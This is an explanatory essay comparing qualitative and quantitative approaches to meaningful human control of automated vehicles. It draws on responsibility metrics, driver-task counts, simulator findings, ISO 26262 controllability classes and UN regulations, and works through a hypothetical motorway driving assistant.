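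The score treats each car as a single unit. When the simulated car steered towards the motorcyclist, it left the motorcyclist with fewer safe moves, whether the driver or the software was steering. An investigator could use the score to compare two vehicles' influence, but would need something like Douer and Meyer's share to divide one vehicle's influence between its driver and its software. The 2023 paper also acknowledges that the score ignores what road users believe and what happened earlier, both of which matter when assigning moral responsibility.

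The original method worked only on a grid, and the number of calculations grew exponentially with the number of road users. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) extends it to continuous movement and shows one way for a car to use the scores when planning a path.

Another problem follows from changing one road user's move at a time. If two cars block the same escape route for a cyclist, sending either one back to its default frees nothing while the other is still there. Each car scores 0, although the cyclist is trapped. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) applies the measure to groups, and changing both cars' moves at once would reveal their joint effect. (As printed there, the formula that should keep individual scores between −1 and 1 turns every score into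 −1. The 2023 version is correct.)

### Counting the driver's tasks

Heikoop and colleagues took a simpler approach and counted driving tasks. For a newly licensed driver, they took 128 skills from European driving-test requirements and 254 rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. From advanced driving courses, they added 65 kinds of behaviour for unfamiliar situations, such as handling a skid. They then worked out which of these each level of automation would remove and what it would add, mostly by reasoning about existing assistance systems.

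| SAE level | Skills | Rules | Behaviours for unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 254 | 65 |
| 1 | 114–127 | 250–255 | 65–81 |
| 2 | 114 | 250 | 81 |
| 3 | 43–114 | 66–250 | 34–81 |

The ranges at level 3 are wide because a system that works only in traffic jams still requires nearly everything from the driver that level 2 does. Heikoop and colleagues also give figures for levels 4 and 5 but describe most of them as speculative. They say nobody has tested the counts empirically.

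The third column is the most informative. Partial automation removes 14 skills but adds 16 behaviours for unfamiliar situations, such as supervising the system and knowing when it is safe to do something else. The total falls only from 447 at level 0 to 445 at level 2, although the driver's job changes from driving to watching. A count gives checking the oil the same weight as emergency braking, a limitation that Heikoop and colleagues accept.

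Counting the driver's tasks would also not capture the difference that the simulator drivers noticed. They had the same tasks under haptic shared control and traded control, so the count would be identical for both modes. But they reported more control in one mode than in the other because the wheel felt different.

### Coarse measures or different things

George and colleagues think their measures may have been too coarse to capture what drivers felt. Most of the measures reduced a whole drive, with nine vehicles to overtake, to one number, while the drivers described particular moments, such as one forceful correction. To keep the survey short, the researchers used only a single question for most feelings. With 24 participants, mainly from a university, they could easily have missed real but modest links between the measures and what drivers felt.

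The statistical model adds to the difficulty because it estimates the effect of each measure while holding the others constant. Reaction time, takeovers, steering force and conflict all reflect the same struggle for control of the steering wheel. If they rise and fall together, it is hard to determine from the model which of them is associated with a rating.

Finer measures would therefore probably reveal more links, but they might not reveal enough. Two of the existing measures, reaction time and time to collision, already described the moment of failure rather than the whole drive, and neither had the predicted link with drivers' sense of control.

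Failing to find a link between drivers' experience of control and the control they have cannot show that the two differ, since a weak experiment would also fail to find one. Better evidence comes from cases in which the two visibly differed. Drivers could feel understood by a controller that followed a recording, and students judged their contribution largely by how good the aid seemed. George and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may report feeling in control when they can do little to affect the outcome.

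Both explanations can be true, but the second is more convincing for tracking, because whether a car responds to a driver's reasons is a fact about the car that the driver can be wrong about. Tracing is partly about the driver's mind, so it still requires drivers' own reports. But whether a driver can react in time should be measured, because confident drivers may be slow.

An experiment could separate the two explanations for tracking by comparing the recorded-path controller with one that learns each driver's preferred path, with both tuned to resist the driver equally. If drivers felt equally understood by both, their ratings would reflect the comfort of the steering. If they rated the adaptive controller higher, they would be detecting something that steering conflict had missed, and a finer measure would be worth looking for.

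## What each approach needs and what it lets a designer change

The third difference between the two approaches is practical. Santoni de Sio and colleagues claimed that the qualitative approach is easier to construct and that the quantitative one gives designers more freedom. An assessor with a list of questions can start interviewing drivers almost at once, whereas building two controllers and comparing them in a driving simulator takes months. Applying both approaches to the same system is a direct way to check these claims.

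The example is a hypothetical level 2 assistant for motorways. It steers and stays two seconds behind the car in front at speeds up to 120 km/h. The driver must watch the road the whole time. The steering motor pushes quite firmly, and buyers get a manual but no training.

### What goes in and what comes out

| Approach | Input | For the motorway assistant | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | List of agents | Driver, engineers, approval official, people in nearby cars | Manufacturer, regulator or outside researcher |
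| Descriptive | Expert ratings | How well each agent understands the car and their own responsibility | Independent assessors |
| Descriptive | Interviews | What drivers expect and how they supervise | Drivers |
| Mathematical | Variables | Following gap, speed, steering force, reaction time | Mostly the manufacturer |
| Mathematical | Functions | How safety changes with the gap | Engineers and researchers |
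| Mathematical | Weights | How much safety counts against traffic flow | Regulators or the public, but in practice often engineers |
| Mathematical | Calibration data | Measured reactions, records of near misses | Laboratories and manufacturers |
| Mathematical | Simulator | Many runs with different settings | Manufacturers and universities |

The descriptive approach lists weak spots and the reasons for them, and may also give a score, such as the cascade's 2 out of 5. The mathematical approach scores every setting and identifies the one that scores best.

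Descriptive evaluation is easier if the assessor only needs a list of people and some informed ratings. Interviews can take much more work. The 103 interviews with Tesla owners produced about 134 hours of conversation to classify. In the quantitative approach, an engineer can write an equation for the following gap quickly, but most of the work is in testing whether it is true.

Who can use each approach also depends on access to its inputs. A motoring organisation can recruit and interview drivers, but it can't read the weights in a manufacturer's software or the forces on a customer's steering wheel. The manufacturer can collect both kinds of data, although it has less reason to publish an unflattering result. Neither approach has had much use outside research. Santoni de Sio and colleagues list as a limitation that they applied their framework mostly in desk research and simulations, with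 little feedback from pilot trials on real roads.

### Fine-tuning the following gap

Suppose the assistant fails to brake when the car in front does. If both cars can brake equally hard, the driver avoids a collision only if the gap in seconds is at least as long as the driver's reaction time. An engineer might express this gradually, because reaction times vary:

safety = 1 − e^(−gap ÷ reaction time)

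Other people on the motorway want traffic to keep moving, and a long gap uses up road and invites others to cut in:

flow = e^(−gap ÷ 5)

Both formulas are invented, and the 5 seconds is a guess. With a reaction time of 2 seconds and equal weights, the combined score is highest at a gap of 3.05 seconds, or about 102 metres at 120 km/h. The engineer's present gap of 2 seconds is therefore 1.05 seconds too short by this measure, a figure that interviews would not produce.

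The best gap depends heavily on the weights, however. It is 1.7 seconds (57 metres) if safety gets 40% of the weight and 4.4 seconds (147 metres) if safety gets 60%. Someone has to decide how much each priority matters before the formula can calculate a gap.

Neither formula includes driver training. To account for it, the engineer needs evidence that training changes a variable in the formulas, such as reaction time. Calvert, Johnsen and George cite an experiment by Shaw and others in which drivers given only a manual took almost ten times as long as drivers with specific training to pay full attention to the road when required. This evidence is promising, but the time taken to pay full attention is not the same as the time taken to press the brake.

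If training did cut the reaction time from 2 seconds to 1, the best gap would fall from 3.05 seconds to 2.0, and the safety score would rise from 0.78 to 0.87. Keeping the 3.05-second gap would raise the score to 0.95. The optimisation therefore trades about half of the possible safety gain for better traffic flow. This might surprise a road authority that had paid for the training, although it follows correctly from the weights.

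### Five changes to the assistant

| Change | Descriptive evaluation | Mathematical formulation |
|---|---|---|
| Larger following gap | Can propose it and compare a few gaps by asking drivers | Can compare all gaps and find the best for given weights |
| Gentler steering | Can propose it and compare how settings feel | Can optimise the force if the model also covers lane keeping |
| Better driver training | Can propose it and compare drivers' understanding afterwards | Can compare courses once someone has measured their effects |
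| Remote supervisor | Can propose the role and check who is responsible | Can calculate staffing once someone has added the role |
| Narrower area of use | Can propose a rule and give the reason for it | Can compare limits if the model includes the relevant conditions |

The steering force shows why the choice of variables matters. Drivers in the simulator study felt less understood when they and the controller pushed against each other, so an engineer might use a computer to minimise that conflict. The result would be a motor that never pushes. To get a useful answer, the engineer must add a variable for how well the car stays in its lane, and would see the need for it by thinking about what drivers want the motor for. Even a variable in the model may have little effect, like speed, which hardly changed in the 2020 cyclist simulation.

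A remote supervisor could not prevent a crash two seconds away, but could talk to an unresponsive driver and call for help. Calvert treats such a supervisor as a third agent, alongside the user and the technology, who is on the boundary between proximal and distal control and can serve as a backup. A computer using only the formulas for gap and flow would have no basis for proposing a remote supervisor.

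Once the role exists, a designer can't tell from a qualitative description how many cars one supervisor can handle. Suppose 200 cars are on the road and each needs three minutes of help every 20 hours. The supervisor gets ten calls an hour and is busy half the time, so if calls arrive at random, about half of the callers will have to wait. With 100 cars, about a quarter will. The company still has to decide how many waiting drivers is too many, but it can now calculate how many cars each limit would allow per supervisor.

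In *Automated Vehicles*, a shorter guide to the same framework, Calvert, Johnsen and George consider a car whose sensors have trouble in low light. Driving at dusk would conflict with the reason not to harm people, so the manufacturer could restrict the system to "sufficient daylight". To decide how much daylight is sufficient, an engineer would need to measure how often the sensors miss things at different light levels.

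Other forms of transport provide some evidence that such restrictions work. Calvert, Johnsen and George report that 42 cities had 64 fully automated metros in 2018, with no known major accident caused primarily by automation failure. Operators had separated the tracks from other traffic, fitted doors between platforms and trains, and staffed central control rooms. A motorway is less sheltered than a metro tunnel but considerably more sheltered than a city street. A designer who adjusts only the vehicle would miss the changes to its surroundings that this comparison suggests.

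In practice, fine-tuning therefore adjusts what somebody has already put in the model. An engineer can extend the model, and a computer that searches many variables at once may find combinations nobody had proposed, such as a longer gap only in heavy rain. Descriptive work can also be incomplete, because the assessor can add a missing person only if they think to ask.

### Designing without equations

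Descriptive methods can guide design as well as evaluation. The most concrete is the set of four properties by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues. Their group of engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers started from the two conditions and brainstormed ways to satisfy them. They illustrate the properties with a car that can complete whole trips by itself but needs its driver to supervise constantly. The manufacturer advertises the car's autonomy, and the car does not monitor whether the driver is paying attention.

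The first property is an explicit moral operational design domain. Designers may decide that the motorway assistant ought not to drive past a crash with people standing on the road, even if it is technically able to. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest finding the relevant reasons through interviews, workshops and reviews of past cases. Designers could enforce some of the limits with geofencing, which confines a system to a mapped area, or borrow "envelope protection" from aircraft, where software blocks commands that would take the plane outside its safe limits.

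Under the second property, people and machines need compatible representations of the situation and of each other's limits. These are incompatible if, for example, the driver thinks the assistant is steering after it has handed the steering back. Designers have to decide what information each side needs, such as whether the car needs only a pedestrian's position and path or also the person's age and intentions.

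The third property concerns the balance between what people can do, may do and must answer for. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from the human factors researcher Frank Flemisch and others, which can be written as

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

The motorway driver has full authority, because turning the wheel overrides the assistant, and full responsibility. If the car warns of danger only at the last second, the driver's ability falls short of both. A designer can fix this by warning earlier, training the driver or giving the driver less responsibility. Authority, responsibility and ability have no units, so a designer can't use the rule to calculate how much earlier the warning should come. A later sentence in the paper reverses the first part of the rule, apparently by mistake.

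The fourth property requires explicit links between what the system does and what people decided. The engineer who sets the car's following distance should know at the time that this is a moral decision. After a crash, an investigator should be able to find out who chose a two-second gap and why. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend logging all such decisions. They admit that this may be stricter than the original tracing condition, but consider it necessary for checking whether the condition holds. A log costs less than a simulator, and it would also make the weights in a mathematical model easier to challenge.

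### Tracing who can make a change

The four properties describe what a finished system should be like. A process diagram by Calvert, Johnsen and George shows how a system can acquire them after it is on the road. The car and its driver are at the centre, surrounded by vehicle designers, regulators, society and traffic. Arrows show two ways control can improve. In "implicit proximal updating", the driver or the car learns from experience, for instance to keep a larger distance after a near miss. In "explicit distal updating", someone further away makes a deliberate change, such as a software update or a training course.

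At the end of 2020, Tesla began to let people play video games on the central screen while the car was moving. The games were officially for passengers, but drivers could play them too. In late 2021, the American road safety regulator opened an investigation covering more than half a million cars, and Tesla disabled the games in moving cars within a week. Mercedes-Benz discovered that some of its cars could show television and internet content while moving, reported itself and corrected the fault. In the diagram of this case, Tesla's correction passes through society and the regulator, while Mercedes-Benz's goes directly from the road to the designers.

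An engineer optimising the following gap would not have identified the video games as a distraction. But Calvert, Johnsen and George note that removing a distraction does not solve the larger problem, because drivers with little to do will find another. They suggest better warnings, awareness campaigns and training, but do not estimate how much any of these would help.

The diagram does come with one equation:

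reasons of the driving system → human reasons + b

Here b is a safety buffer for any mismatch between the two. It could be extra time for a handover or a request that the driver confirm a manoeuvre. These have different units, and the paper gives no value for either. A designer can use the equation as a reminder to leave a margin, but needs a calculation or an experiment to choose its size.

Calvert and colleagues turn the diagram into a joint exercise for manufacturers and authorities. The participants discuss which human reasons matter most now and in a few years, which of them already appear in policy documents, and who has which role in supervision. They then work through what-if scenarios, asking who would be morally responsible if something went wrong and how to reduce the risk. For the motorway assistant, one scenario might be a driver who falls asleep, and the participants would soon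 find that nobody is assigned to respond.

Calvert's 2025 framework extends the approach beyond vehicles, using nine principles derived from literature on several kinds of autonomous system. They include tracking and tracing, a view of the whole system, the involvement of a broad range of people, clear roles for humans and machines, and redundancy, meaning a backup when something fails. Redundancy, which was not in the original theory, makes a remote supervisor or an automatic emergency stop an obvious option to consider.

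A designer applies the principles in five steps, each with guiding questions. The designer identifies the parts of the system, examines control close to the technology, examines control further from it, traces the chain of control back to capable people, and considers how the system will respond to human reasons. For the motorway assistant, the second step covers the driver and the car, and the third covers engineers, driving schools and regulators. In the fourth, the designer would ask how each of them exerts control and whether a licence or a backup is needed to ensure they can.

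The last step is the least developed. Calvert says the details of tracking lie deep in the system's technical design, which is outside the paper's scope, and acknowledges that the framework captures tracking less easily than tracing. So the framework might lead the designer to consult other motorists about following distance, but the designer would still have to work out how to turn their answers into software. Calvert collected no data on whether designers who use the framework produce better systems, and calls it guidance rather than a process to follow blindly.

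### Eleven experts and eight problems

Researchers at Delft gathered 11 invited experts from universities, applied research institutes, industry and government to discuss where human control of automated vehicles falls short. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025) reports eight problems on which they broadly agreed:

- Drivers at levels 2 and 3 often misunderstand their role or even which mode the car is in.
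- Automated cars drive more rigidly than people, which may cause new types of accidents.
- Manufacturers overstate what their systems can do, and communicate poorly with drivers and regulators.
- Driving tests do not prepare people to supervise automation.
- Cars lack adequate backups for when the human fails.
- Responsibility is unclear when the car is driving but needs a human to intervene.
- Regulations are vague, and regulators interpret them differently.
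- Commercial pressure is moving faster than regulation.

A designer could adjust a setting to reduce the new types of accidents, for instance by making the car brake more predictably. Most of the other problems concern people and institutions, which a model of vehicle motion leaves out. Identifying these problems took only one workshop, which supports the claim that descriptive work is easier to start.

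The participants also proposed three remedies. The first was groups in which governments, manufacturers and researchers learn from one another, preferably about specific uses such as trucking. The second was continuous assessment of drivers, with checks that are updated as the software changes. The third was safety certification that continues after approval and covers every update that affects the car's behaviour.

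The workshop did not address which problem to tackle first, so it would not help a regulator decide whether to fund driver training or better backups. The participants noted that certification needs substantial research into what counts as appropriate behaviour for an automated car, so they were partly asking for measurements.

It is also unclear how much the concept of meaningful human control contributed. The organisers opened with a presentation on it, so the participants' agreement that it has an essential role is weak evidence. The paper concedes that people can see these problems without the concept, and claims only that it helps to highlight them and find solutions.

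### An established number for drivers' ability

Carmakers already use a numerical measure that covers part of the tracing condition. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers consider how a system could malfunction. They rate each resulting hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how controllable the hazard is. Controllability is the likelihood that the driver or someone else involved can avoid the harm.

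| Class | Description | People able to avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90% |

Suppose a fault makes the assistant's motor steer towards the next lane. The result could be fatal and the car is often in traffic, so severity and exposure both get the highest rating. If the fault is in controllability class C3, the standard assigns it level D, the strictest of its four safety integrity levels. Class C2 would give level C, and class C1 level B. An engineer could limit the motor's force so that more drivers can hold the car in its lane, which might move the fault into a lower controllability class, but the same limit could leave the motor too weak for sharp bends.

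The percentages are hard to establish by testing. If 20 drivers take part in a test and all of them cope, the engineers can be 95% confident only that at least 86% of similar drivers would. To show 90% with the same confidence, they would need 29 successes without a failure, and to show 99% they would need 299. Engineers therefore often rely on judgement and earlier data, as someone filling in the cascade does. But the classes have written definitions with numerical boundaries, so two engineers who disagree can identify the point in dispute.

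ISO 26262 also has engineers assess controllability for a driver who is fit to drive, has a licence and takes the care the law requires, although they must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. This assumption matters a great deal for a level 2 car because supervising automation tends to make drivers less alert. A fault that 95% of attentive drivers could handle may belong in class C3 after an hour of uneventful motorway driving.

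The standard covers only malfunctions. A separate standard, Safety of the Intended Functionality, covers systems that work as designed and still misread the road, as in the fatal Florida crash. Controllability is also only about avoiding harm. A good controllability rating does not show that the car responds to anyone's other reasons, that drivers know what they are responsible for, or that someone at the manufacturer would answer for the fault. Controllability measures ability, which is one part of tracing, more precisely than the cascade does.

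### What UN rules ask manufacturers to show

International rules for level 2 systems combine numbers with judgement in a similar way. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets conditions for approving vehicles with "driver control assistance systems". The suppliers' association CLEPA explains that the driver remains fully responsible for monitoring the surroundings and the system.

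*New UN regulation paves the way*, by the European transport partnership ERTICO, describes the original requirements. Drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, and the car had to monitor whether they were watching the road and sound an alarm after 5 seconds if they were not. Manufacturers also needed strategies to teach drivers what they needed to know about the system and keep them from overestimating it.

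The 5-second limit is easy to test, and the effect of changing it is easy to calculate. At 120 km/h, a car travels 167 metres in that time. A driver using the motorway assistant could look away for 4 seconds without an alarm, which is twice the time gap to the car ahead. It is harder to test whether a driver has "appropriate knowledge", and an interview may reveal more than a camera pointed at the driver's eyes.

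The rules for level 2 are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises amendments proposed in April 2026. They cover manoeuvres that the car starts by itself off the motorway and periods when it does not prompt drivers to hold the wheel. They also include requirements for controllability in complex situations, assistance with keeping a safe following distance, physical tests, monitoring of cars in use and a safety management system at the manufacturer. Several of the five changes to the invented assistant would therefore interest a regulator as well as a designer.

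In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for vehicles that do all the driving themselves. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They need an audited safety management system covering the product's whole life, and evidence from simulations, test tracks and real roads. They must also record safety data in the car, show that their virtual test tools are credible, and keep monitoring and reporting the car's performance after sale.

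GlobalAutoRegs reports that at a session in March 2026, Japan's representative explained that the draft rules relied more on safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case than on strict tests with pass marks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The drafts also had numerical requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists amendments proposed in May that would set a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared in the requirements for fallback, and require the car to record images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after.

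A manufacturer under these rules needs both kinds of work, since a simulation can provide evidence about risk but people must argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. The requirements that UN News lists are closer to tracking than to tracing, because they cover how the vehicle performs and whether it obeys traffic law. An audited safety management system might record who approved a following distance, but the list does not require checking whether that person understood its effect on the road or accepted responsibility for it.
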